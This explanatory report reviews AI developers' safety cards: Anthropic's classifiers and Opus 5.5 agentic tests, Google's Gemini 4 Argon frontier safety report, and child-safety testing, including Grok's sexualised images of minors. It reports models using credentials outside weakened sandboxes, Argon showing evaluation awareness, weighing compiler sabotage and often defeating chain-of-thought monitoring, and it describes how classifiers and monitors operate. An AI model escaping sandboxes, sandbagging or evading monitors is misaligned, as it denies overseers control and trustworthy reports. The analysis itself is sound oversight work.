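The most worrying safety results for Opus 5.5 come from tests in which it acted as an agent, writing code or operating a computer. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

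The two results may both have occurred because Anthropic trained the model to comply more readily with anything that resembles security work, which would increase both kinds of help. A model that had only become worse at distinguishing good requests from bad ones should also have refused more of the legitimate tasks. The results therefore suggest that training changed the model's threshold for refusing. They don't show that the model became better at recognising malicious requests, and anyone relying on training alone would be less protected than before.

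How much this matters to customers depends on the other layers. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a model refuses 90% of malicious requests and a classifier catches 95% of the rest, so 0.5% get through. If the model's refusal rate drops to 80% and the classifier stays equally good, 1% get through. The product's overall refusal rate has only fallen from 99.5% to 99%, but an attacker now succeeds twice as often. With any starting numbers, attackers' success rate doubles if the model lets through twice the share of malicious requests and the classifier still catches the same share of those.

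A classifier also helps only with the subjects it covers. Anthropic's descriptions of its real-time safeguards focus on cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model. Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations in long conversations, areas where it probably depends more on its safety training alone. A helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 was also better than Opus 5 at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign, but slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

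Opus 5.5 did much better at respecting limits on its own actions. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate an agent, where the agent could solve most tasks only by escaping. Opus 5.5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also reports that the model had the best scores to date on the company's main alignment test.

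A model can therefore become better at staying within its limits while becoming more willing to help a malicious user. Anthropic's training evidently affects these two behaviors separately, so a good alignment score is weak evidence that the model will refuse to help with misuse.

### How the classifiers block text

Anthropic set out its plans for layered protection in October 2024. It would control access, run classifiers on prompts and answers in real time, use slower monitoring to look for misuse afterwards, and respond quickly to jailbreaks. The slower monitoring could start with a small model that scanned everything and passed anything suspicious to a stronger one.

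Anthropic calls its real-time filters constitutional classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is and isn't acceptable in a field. A language model uses the rules to write many examples of acceptable and unacceptable requests and answers, and the classifier learns to tell them apart. If Anthropic changes the rules, it can generate new examples and retrain the classifier without retraining Claude. Anthropic also calls the document that describes Claude's values a constitution, but that document guides the training of Claude itself.

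One classifier examines the user's prompt and another examines the answer. Claude writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the answer classifier updates its score as each token appears. If the score gets too high, the system can stop the answer partway. This helps when a harmless-looking prompt leads to a dangerous answer, and users don't have to wait for the whole answer before the check begins.

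The hardest problem is deciding how high the score should be before the system intervenes. Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. If 100 in a million requests were dangerous, a classifier that caught 95% of them and wrongly blocked 0.5% of the rest would stop 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Anthropic could block fewer harmless requests by requiring a higher score, but more dangerous ones would then get through.

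Anthropic accepts this tradeoff for its most capable models, giving both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 a wider safety margin than it wants to keep while it works on reducing false positives. It reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for either model. "Critical" here describes how serious the jailbreak is, not how capable the model is, and the finding doesn't rule out less serious jailbreaks.

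The false positives were most obvious with Fable 5, the first version. Mowshowitz complained in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions caused the system to switch to Opus 4.8. Opus 5's classifiers intervened 85% less often than Fable's, partly because the rules changed. Anthropic allowed Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, which defenders often need to do, but continued to block searches in compiled programs, which are more common in attacks. Fewer blocks can therefore result from a more permissive policy as well as a more accurate classifier.

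In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those two categories made up nearly all the blocks, cybersecurity accounted for roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks, so the improvement mostly benefits programmers. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. To confirm that, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous requests each version caught in the same test, because the number of blocks alone can't show whether accuracy improved.

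When Fable 5.2's classifiers intervene, cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests go to Opus 5. A student who triggered the filter by accident can then get a slightly weaker answer, which is much better than none, but the fallback model's own training and safeguards still have to work against dangerous requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports a similar arrangement for Opus 5.5, with Opus 4.8 handling most cybersecurity tasks.

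### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

Fable and Mythos have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so any difference in what the two will do must come from outside the weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity allow the company to offer it to everyone.

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
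|---|---|---|
| Weights | Shared with Mythos | Shared with Fable |
| Direct access | General public | Organisations that Anthropic has verified |
| High-risk cybersecurity | Blocks tasks such as writing exploits | More permissive for approved users |
| Biology | Blocks most research tasks | More permissive for approved users |

Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, so an organisation with a good reason to work on vaccines doesn't automatically get help with exploits. Business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through a product called Claude Security, even if they are outside the cyber programme. The product scans their code for flaws but doesn't let them ask the model for anything they like. The previous version suggested repairs for a person to review.

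OpenAI similarly separated safeguards from weights for GPT-Rosalind-6, but Anthropic has built a whole product line on this separation. Anthropic can adjust the safeguards or approve a new customer without training another model, and it can test the model's underlying abilities on almost the same system that it sells.

Readers of the cards need to check which version Anthropic tested. For the 5.1 models, it ran the general harmlessness tests on Mythos, so the results describe the model with fewer protections than a typical Fable user has. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one part of the card and no safeguards in another. The difference matters for biology and cybersecurity, because a result with no safeguards would be evidence about training alone.

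The arrangement also makes the weights very valuable to a thief, who would get the model without Fable's classifiers, so Anthropic includes security against theft among its protections for CB-1. Anthropic also tries to stop rivals from training models on Claude's answers. It said that techniques it later used in Fable 5.2 had reduced the data such rivals could collect by 90% to 99%.

Some of the outside protections reduce privacy. The safeguards check for patterns of misuse across multiple requests, so Anthropic normally keeps data for 30 days. It is testing a version for large customers that runs the monitoring on data stored in their own systems.

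For AI research, Anthropic instead built the protection into the model weights, so verified Mythos users can't get it removed by applying for broader access. While training the 5.2 models, the company limited improvements in certain skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models. Help Net Security reports that performance in those areas stayed roughly level with Opus 5.5, while Anthropic says related abilities such as coding were unaffected.

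## Gemini 4: content safety limits and critical capability levels

Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page report on the safety of Gemini 4 Argon, its most advanced model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index listed no other Gemini 4 model in late November 2026. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, his review of both documents, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but was frustrated by scores he couldn't interpret. Some of that difficulty arises because Google tends to compare a model with its predecessors.

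### Content safety as a change from older models

Google kept the content policies from earlier models for Gemini 4. They prohibit, among other things, child sexual abuse material and medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. The medical rule is unusual because it depends on an answer's accuracy, and a model can break it while answering a patient's sincere question. Google also scores refusals and tone.

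Mowshowitz sums up the card's results for safety, tone and refusals as "number is better". Google found that Argon produced less prohibited content than Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, and gave better answers about physical and mental health. Its hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell by more than two thirds.

A relative improvement doesn't tell the reader how often the new model fails. In this table, which uses invented numbers, the new model breaks policy 70% less often than the old one on all three tests:

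| Test | Old model's violation rate | New model's violation rate | New model's violations per 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 18% | 1,800 |
| B | 6% | 1.8% | 180 |
| C | 0.6% | 0.18% | 18 |

A developer could truthfully report "70% fewer violations" for each test, even though the new model still gives a prohibited answer almost one time in five on test A and about once in 550 prompts on test C.

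The reader can still infer an upper limit. If the old violation rate is *v*₀ and the relative reduction is *r*, the new rate is

*v*₁ = (1 − *r*) × *v*₀.

Since *v*₀ can't be more than 100%, *v*₁ can't be more than 1 − *r*. A hallucination rate that has fallen by more than two thirds must therefore be below about 33%, but this bound isn't very useful. The reader also needs to know whether a change is relative or in percentage points. If a rate starts at 10%, a "5% reduction" could bring it down to 9.5% or 5%.

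One published absolute rate would help readers a lot, because they could calculate the current rate by applying each later change to it. That works only if the developer keeps using the same test and always compares a model with the one before it. Mowshowitz found that Google sometimes compared Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro and sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller model from September, and chose the measures so that Argon always did better. He considers the results on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the clearest case.

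The choice of comparison model can determine whether a new model appears safer or less safe. For example, if an older Pro model breaks policy on 6% of prompts, a recent Flash model on 10% and the new model on 7%, the new model has 30% fewer violations than Flash but about 17% more than Pro. A developer that reports only the comparison with Flash would be presenting the new model as an improvement even though it breaks policy more often than the older Pro model.

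A reasonable argument for reporting changes is that a change on a fixed set of prompts shows more clearly whether training helped, whereas absolute rates, including OpenAI's, depend on how hard the prompts are. But Google could publish both figures and explain how it chose the prompts.

Google says only that the results of its content safety red teaming "satisfied required launch thresholds". Outsiders can't tell how strict these thresholds are, as with Meta's launch requirements for Muse Spark.

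### How Google sets a critical capability level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers only severe risks from the high-impact abilities of frontier models. Google's wider responsibility policies cover other harms, including child sexual abuse material, which Google tests for before launch.

Google published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, the third frontier developer to adopt such a framework, and has revised it three times. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk notes that the current version, from April 2026, is the only one released without a press release. It covers misuse, which includes CBRN weapons, cyberattack and harmful manipulation, and the danger from models that automate AI research or act against their developers' intentions. Google still has a threshold for manipulation, while OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025.

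The framework is built around critical capability levels, Google's thresholds for abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. According to its frontier safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind sets these levels by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then working out the minimum set of abilities a model would need for each one.

Under this method, a model that lacks one necessary ability is below the level, however good it is at everything else. That gives evaluators a clear task, but the reliability of the result depends on how complete Google's list of routes to harm is. A model below the level could still be dangerous if an attacker could succeed in a way that Google hadn't thought of, perhaps with people or ordinary software doing some of the work.

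Google also sets alert thresholds for test results below a critical capability level. Reaching one is an early warning that a model is getting close to that level, which gives Google time to run more tests and prepare safeguards. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical capability level. Version 3.1 of the framework also has a "tracked capability level" for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to hide what it is doing and to understand its own circumstances.

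### What Google found on weapons and cyberattack

Google tested Argon in all these areas and saw a "significant step up in capability" over earlier Gemini models. It named three levels that the model might be approaching:

| Level | What it would indicate, in Google's words | Result for Argon before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Uplift Level 1 (critical) | "significant uplift of threat actors pursuing high-impact cyberattacks" | Google can't rule out that it is approaching the level |
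| CBRN Uplift Level 1 (critical), for biological information | "informational uplift with severe harm potential" | Same |
| Stealth and Situational Awareness (tracked) | "undermining or evading human oversight without additional mitigations" | Same |

The CBRN finding applies only to biology, so it doesn't suggest that Argon is near the level for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also concerns information, whereas much of the difficulty in making a biological weapon is in the practical work. These short descriptions don't specify the attacker's skill, which is central to OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds.

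When OpenAI and Anthropic can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, they may treat it as having done so. Google says only that it can't rule out that Argon is "approaching" the critical capability level. Taken literally, that could mean Argon is some way below the level or has already passed it. Whether Argon has reached the level matters because Google's policy is to have mitigation plans ready for when a model does. Google did add safeguards for Argon, so the ambiguity probably had little practical effect.

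The wording also doesn't show how much progress Google's models have made. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already set off the cyber alert in February, so it too could have been described as approaching the level.

Google was much more confident about Argon's cyber skills in its product announcement. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said the model could autonomously find, validate and patch critical software flaws, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*. Google also said Argon had found a flaw that other frontier models had missed in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. These are defensive uses, but attackers also have to find a flaw first.

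Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench, a test of repairing security flaws, the same as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cyber, while Google says Argon may only be approaching Google's Level 1. Critical requires much more advanced ability than the uplift in Level 1. The two models may differ greatly in attack skills that a repair test doesn't measure. The two companies may also rate the same model differently, and a shared test of attacks would help explain the gap in ratings.

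It is also uncertain how the model behaves when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz reports that evaluation awareness is much higher in Argon than in earlier Gemini models, with mixed evidence on how much it affects the results. He quotes Argon deciding against sabotaging a compiler because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but the reason is not very reassuring, since it might not apply when the model expects nobody to publish the result. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its CBRN assessment.

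Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work and people remain involved.

### Evidence for the safeguards

Google (2026) says in its annual responsibility update that it uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train models to follow its content policies, then adds protections outside the model. These include safety filters and "conditional system instructions", which are presumably instructions that the product adds to a conversation in certain circumstances. Like Meta's system prompt, these instructions could change how often the model itself refuses.

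For Argon, Google lists several kinds of automated check that run while the model is in use:

- classifiers that are themselves language models, with instructions or extra training for the task;
- probes that look for warning signs in the model's internal activity;
- fixed rules that search for known patterns of text or malicious code;
- classifiers that use a numerical representation of what the text means;
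- monitors that read the model's chain of thought.

After launch, Google also looks for signs of deliberate misuse and takes action against accounts. Mowshowitz wanted to know more about how these layers work, but Google keeps the descriptions vague to protect trade secrets. The list shows that Google relies on more than one kind of filter, but it isn't evidence that the filters catch dangerous requests.

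The more relevant evidence is in the report's chapter on misuse safeguards. For both cyber and weapons, Google ran coverage evaluations, which check whether the safeguards respond across the range of dangerous requests, and adversarial robustness tests, which check whether they still work when someone tries to get around them. Google also assesses how severe a jailbreak is, which a count of successful jailbreaks doesn't measure.

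The coverage tests are for CBRN as a whole, but the robustness section deals only with chemical and biological harm. Google gives about 34 pages to whether Argon could help with weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, and about eight to how well the safeguards against misuse performed. This balance seems wrong, because a model that may be close to two critical capability levels depends heavily on its safeguards.

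In its summary, Google says that it introduced mitigations to ensure that Argon "remains safe to use". This is a judgement about residual risk, and readers need the test results to assess it. Some cards for smaller models give even less information. In the known limitations section of the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, Google says that it has "recently strengthened the mitigations across Frontier Safety" and is still working on jailbreak resistance. An outsider can't tell from this what changed or how much it helped.

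Google reports strong resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Mowshowitz calls this resistance world class. But prompt injection is a third party's attack on the user, so resisting it doesn't show that the model would refuse a user who wanted to build a weapon.

Google describes chain-of-thought monitoring as one of its most effective techniques for controlling the model. The company avoids training Argon directly against its monitors, because the model might then learn to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour. According to Mowshowitz, Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has a reason to, but doing so worsens its performance on hard tasks. Monitoring should therefore be most reliable on tasks that require long reasoning, which probably include many of the most dangerous ones.

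Kavukcuoglu said that trusted defenders and Google's own teams get Argon "without cyber guardrails". The defenders belong to Google's Fairwind programme, so for them Google relies on vetting people rather than blocking requests. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar arrangements. Google's framework also recommends a level of security against model theft for each critical capability level.

### Late cards and short ones

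Google used to document its models much less thoroughly. On April 9, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit in Seoul. Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", an answer it had first given a week earlier.

When the card appeared, an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google replied that it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". According to Fortune, the expert pointed out that Google might then publish no separate results for versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

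The Argon report largely answers the complaint about brevity, at least for Google's flagship. It is harder to check whether Google has solved the timing problem. According to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*, defenders began using Argon on September 30, 2026, while Google took part in a voluntary US government process for pre-release access and continued to adjust the guardrails. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general availability on October 13. Google's index lists the card as last updated that same day, so it doesn't show whether the first users had a card to read.

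Google's promise of one full report per family is also weaker than it sounds, because it releases new versions so often. Between May and September 2026, it published or updated cards for four successive Flash models, from 3.5 to 3.8. Google refers readers to the 3.6 Flash card for more on Gemini 3.7 Flash's limitations and acceptable uses.

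## Child sexual abuse: how it is tested and reported

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta handle child sexual abuse under their content policies, outside the safety frameworks they use for weapons. Meta named child safety as a critical risk for Llama 4 but gave no results. Developers publish less evidence on this harm than on biological weapons, partly because the law limits what they can test.

Developers also use two overlapping terms. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) usually means images and videos, though some companies include text. Child sexual abuse and exploitation (CSAE) is broader and includes grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust in order to abuse them. A model could do well on tests for one and badly on tests for the other, so readers need to know which one a developer tested.

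### A harm with no capability threshold

Uplift, the basis of most weapons thresholds, makes little sense for sexual images of children, because the image is itself the harm and is illegal in many countries. A threshold based on ability would also fail to separate a new frontier model from much older ones, because image generators that anyone can download are already able to produce realistic material of this kind.

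The content track is also a poor fit because it produces an average. A developer might reasonably accept that a model breaks its policy on insults once in a hundred hard prompts, but the same rate is much harder to accept for sexual images of children. A single image can depict a real child, and copies may circulate for years.

Grooming is closer to the kind of harm that uplift studies measure. An offender might ask a model for advice or a message to send, and the harm comes when he uses it. A developer could in principle study how much the model adds to what the offender could do without it, but in practice developers mostly check whether the model refuses.

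Models also have to avoid refusing too much. Survivors, parents, teachers and social workers have good reasons to ask about abuse, and a chatbot that refuses to answer them could leave a child without help.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* shows how developers separate this harm from weapons. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, treats its biology and chemistry benchmarks as threshold tests under its safety framework. It calls child safety its highest-severity refusal category but reports it under "general output safety", next to ordinary chat refusals.

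### What the five developers publish

The table compares cards that the five developers published between December 2025 and October 2026.

| Card | Category | Result | Number of prompts | Text or images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | "Sexual/minors" | 0.970 within policy on hard prompts | Not stated | Text |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Grooming and sexualisation, in one CSAE test | Comparable to earlier models; refused 0.04% of harmless requests | 5,000 standard and 1,000 harder per category | Text |
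| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | CSAM, within the general content policies | Less prohibited content overall than Gemini 3.1 Pro; unpublished launch thresholds met | Not stated | Separate cards for image generators |
| Meta, Muse Spark | "Child safety", one of dozens of categories | Unpublished launch requirements met | Not stated | Several types, with no separate results |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | "CSAM and child safety" | Complied with 0.00% of harmful requests | Not stated | Chat conversations |

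These results don't support a ranking, because OpenAI deliberately chose prompts that its earlier models had handled badly. Its score of 0.970 means that about 3% of answers broke policy, compared with xAI's 0.00%. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on an easier standard set in July 2025, the score for the same category was 1.000. The 0.970 score is more informative because it leaves room to see whether the next model improves.

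OpenAI has been relaxing its rules on sexual content for adults, which raises the question of whether its models have also become more willing to produce sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* card reports that GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version of the model, refuses fewer requests for sexualised text, but that testing "suggests" this did not affect content involving minors. That is plausible, since a model can learn to treat the two differently, but before-and-after scores for that version in the "sexual/minors" category would be better evidence.

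A score of zero is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of prompts. A model that gives a prohibited answer to one harmful request in 200 would have about a 60% chance of making no mistakes on a test of 100 such requests, but would almost certainly make at least one on a test of 5,000. xAI does not say how many conversations its suite contained.

xAI's method has nevertheless improved. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* of September 2025, the company listed 12 kinds of serious crime in its refusal test. Three concerned children: creating or distributing CSAM, sexually exploiting a child, and enticing or soliciting one. The others ranged from hacking to chemical weapons, and xAI published one pooled answer rate of 0.00 for all of them.

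That figure was rounded to two decimal places, so the true rate could have been almost one in 200. If the child-abuse categories made up a quarter of the prompts and accounted for all the failures, the model could have answered nearly one in 50 of those requests. There is no evidence that it did, but a pooled score can't rule it out. The Grok 4.6 test reports child safety separately and uses conversations of several turns.

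### Anthropic's merged test

Anthropic used to describe the contents of its child-safety tests in more detail. Its *Claude 4.1 System Card* lists sexualisation, grooming, the promotion of child marriage and other forms of abuse. The tests combined human-written and synthetic prompts.

With Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic merged its separate grooming and sexualisation evaluations into a single CSAE evaluation, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of the card's appendix. It also split its combined evaluation for suicide and eating disorders into two.

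It can make sense to merge the child-abuse tests, because a conversation can involve both grooming and sexualisation, and one larger test gives a more precise overall rate than two small ones. But a combined rate can hide a change in one part. Suppose a test has equal numbers of prompts on each subject, and the old model fails on 0.2% of both. If the new model never fails on sexualisation but fails on 0.4% of grooming prompts, the combined rate is still 0.2%, even though the new model fails on grooming prompts twice as often.

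The two parts also depend on different abilities. Refusing to write a sexual story about a child mainly requires recognising the request. Grooming is often harder to spot, because a message to a child can look friendly when read alone. A model may improve on one without improving on the other.

Mythos Preview performed about as well as earlier models on harmful requests. It refused 0.04% of harmless ones, compared with 0.67% for Opus 4.6. The lower rate helps people who need to discuss abuse.

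Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged "room for improvement in some areas of child safety" in its *Claude Fable 5* card. It largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt in its claude.ai app, which was quick but protected only the app's users. It planned to work on the problem in training for future models.

Anthropic then reported that Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8, and in September that Opus 5.5 performed comparably to Opus 5. A series of accurate comparisons like these can still miss a slow decline, because several drops can add up even when each is within the margin of error. Readers can check for this only if Anthropic keeps publishing rates from the same test.

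### Text scores and image generators

Much of the public concern is about images, but most of the figures above come from text. A language model's refusal rate is poor evidence about an image generator, even when both are in the same app, because the generator may have its own training data and filters.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card of April 2026 describes classifiers that check the user's prompt, any uploaded image and the finished picture. OpenAI tested the whole system with difficult prompts designed to produce images that break its policies. It also runs several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors. The whole-system tests do not show what the image model would produce without the classifiers.

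Google publishes separate cards for its image and video generators. Google DeepMind updated the card for Nano Banana 2.1, an image model, a week before it updated the Argon card. A parent who wants to know how safe the Gemini app is for a child may therefore have to read several documents.

### How developers try to prevent it

Developers can start by removing known abuse images from the training data so that the model does not learn from them. OpenAI uses safety classifiers to keep sexual content involving minors out of the data for its GPT-5.6 models. Meta also filtered data for Llama 4.

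An image generator trained on both adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two, even if all abuse images were filtered out of its training data. Developers can reduce this risk by also excluding one of the two kinds of material. Most would probably rather exclude the adult content, because a generator trained without pictures of children would be bad at making birthday cards and school posters.

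The next layer is refusal training. xAI trained Grok 4.1 on examples of good responses to harmful and harmless requests. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that xAI trained Grok 4.20 to reason about the refusal policy before answering, then used reinforcement learning on both kinds of request to help it distinguish them more accurately.

Developers also scan what users upload. The usual method for known material is hash matching, in which software calculates a short digital fingerprint of an image and compares it with a list of fingerprints from confirmed abuse images. Companies can store and share these fingerprints without storing the images. Good systems still recognise an image after small changes, but they can't recognise one that isn't on the list. This is a serious limitation for generative AI, because most of its output is new.

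Companies therefore add classifiers that estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes how the company matches uploads against known material, including a library vetted by the child-protection organisation Thorn, and runs Thorn's classifier to find possible new material. A child safety team reports the cases it finds. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points outside developers to similar tools, including a list of AI-generated abuse images from NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation.

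Google's *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people* describes a comparable arrangement for younger users. Some checks identify known CSAM, and others assess whether a query might break Google's policies. Depending on the result, the system blocks the request or gives a safer answer.

Outsiders have very little evidence on how well these classifiers work. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five commercially available classifiers for new abuse material, and Thorn and Google supply nearly all the ones that platforms have disclosed using. With so few suppliers, a weakness in one classifier could affect many companies. The article argues that suppliers should publish model cards showing, among other things, how their classifiers perform on photographs and on AI-generated images. That comparison would be especially useful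 because a classifier trained on photographs might do worse on AI-generated images.

OpenAI now lists a model card for its own CSAM image classifier. Such cards could report how many abusive images a detector misses and how many innocent family photographs it flags, which refusal rates don't measure.

### The Safety by Design commitments

Most of these measures appear in Safety by Design, a set of commitments organised by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on responsible technology. The two organisations announced the commitments in April 2024 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Stability AI and several smaller companies. xAI was not part of the launch.

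The commitments cover three stages of a model's life:

- During development, companies agree to remove abuse material from training data and report what they confirm. They also agree to address the risk of training image, video and audio generators on adult sexual content together with depictions of children, and to stress-test their models.
- At release, they agree to look for abusive prompts and outputs, and to assess models for the risk before hosting them.
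- After release, they agree to keep harmful tools off their services, remove abuse material from their platforms and invest in research.

The commitments are more specific than most company statements on child safety. The point about training data is particularly useful because it identifies a cause of the problem that ordinary filtering would miss. But the commitments are voluntary, and they set no maximum failure rate or minimum number of tests. A company can follow them and publish only a statement that its model passed.

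The commitment to stress-test models also has an important qualification, which is that companies must stay within the law.

### The legal risk of testing

A tester who gets a model to generate sexual images of children has produced material that the law prohibits. In tests for help with biological weapons, an expert can read the model's answer, which may be sensitive but is not usually a crime to have.

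In the United States, federal law makes it a crime to produce child pornography or knowingly possess it. The definition covers visual depictions, including images altered to show an identifiable child and computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from those of a real child. The law has no general exemption for companies that want to test their models. A narrow defence is available to someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but relying on it for a large testing programme would be reckless.

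Employees who test for this harm could face personal liability. Prosecutors might never charge a company that was honestly trying to make its product safer, but the company's lawyers can't promise testers that. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to test less thoroughly for this harm than for others, even though they have good reason to care about it.

Developers can partly get around the problem by testing text refusals or checking whether a filter blocks a request before the model makes an image. These tests are valuable, but they don't show what the model would do if someone got past the filter. Testing is even harder for independent researchers, who don't have a developer's legal department or its existing relationship with law enforcement.

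In November 2025, by contrast, the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. The government's main example of a possible tester was the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images online. The amendment would also cover testing for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The ordinary offences would still apply to anyone without authorisation.

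This seems to be a clear improvement, because testers could examine the model before release instead of waiting for abusers to find its weaknesses. The authorisation should come with strict rules on storing and destroying the images, and on protecting staff from the psychological effects of viewing them. An American company could probably not rely on a British authorisation for tests in California, so a developer with offices in both countries might have to do this work in Britain.

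### The Grok images of early 2026

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on the social network X, where people can publicly ask it to create or edit pictures. Around the end of December 2025, users began asking it in large numbers to alter photographs of women and girls to show them in revealing clothing or wearing even less.

Reuters (2026) reported on January 2 that the Grok account had posted about "lapses in safeguards" and images of minors "in minimal clothing". Screenshots showed the account's public media page full of altered pictures. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) described another post, an apology for an image made on December 28 of two girls who appeared to be between 12 and 16.

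A user had prompted Grok to write the apology, and xAI itself had said nothing for days, yet news reports often treated these posts as admissions. A chatbot can produce a convincing apology without any information about what went wrong, so the posts are weak evidence about the cause or about whether xAI was reviewing its safeguards. The images on the public page were much better evidence that something had failed.

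In its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) of Grok, Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, cited an average of nearly 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" image requests an hour in early January. Most of the people targeted were adults, so the figure is not a count of child abuse images. The group also noted that people had used the Grok account to make sexual deepfakes since the summer of 2025.

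xAI's safety documents contained little warning of the episode. The most recent card before it was the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November. It lists CSAM among the subjects that input filters reject and reuses the single-turn refusal test from earlier cards.

That evidence could be accurate and still have almost no bearing on what happened, because the test measured whether the language model would assist with requests that broke policy, while the failure involved images. Whether an edit is abusive can depend on who is in the photograph, so a filter that checks only the text of a request would miss some of the worst cases. The card also covers CSAM, but some of the images of girls in revealing clothes may fall outside a strict legal definition of it. A system built to block only clearly illegal material could let through many sexualised images of children.

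xAI also had a new safety framework. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is dated December 31, three days after the image in the apology. It deals mainly with malicious use and loss of control. In it, xAI observes that it is "difficult to comprehensively anticipate" everything the public might do with an AI model. That is true in general, but sexual misuse of an image editor was one of the easiest risks to predict.

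More specific warnings had appeared months before the episode. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* reported that some xAI workers said they had come across AI-generated CSAM. Grok already had a "spicy" setting for images and video. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told the outlet that a company without a firm line against unpleasant content would face "a more complex problem with more gray areas".

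Pfefferkorn's point explains why allowing nude images of adults can weaken protection for children. A generator that allows them has to judge whether the person in each picture is 17 or 19, which is difficult even for people, and it will sometimes mistake a child for an adult. A generator that refuses all nudity doesn't need to estimate age.

### How X and the regulators responded

X first blamed its users. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that X's safety team warned that users who prompted Grok to make illegal material could lose their accounts or face legal action, but announced no changes to Grok. Suspending offenders is reasonable, but it doesn't help a child who already appears in a generated image.

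On January 9, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then use the feature, and they were easier to identify, but the tool could still produce the same images. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media objected that putting the feature behind a paywall instead of removing it was a business model, "not an oversight." A few days later, X said it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using the account to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

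Governments responded unusually fast. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, and California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI two days later. On January 26, the European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The episode did not immediately change how xAI tested its language models. The Grok 4.20 card, from April 2026, used the same set of single requests as before. However, Grok 4.20 writes text and a separate tool called Grok Imagine makes the pictures, so readers needed test results for the image tool, rather than more text prompts, to tell whether xAI had fixed the problem.

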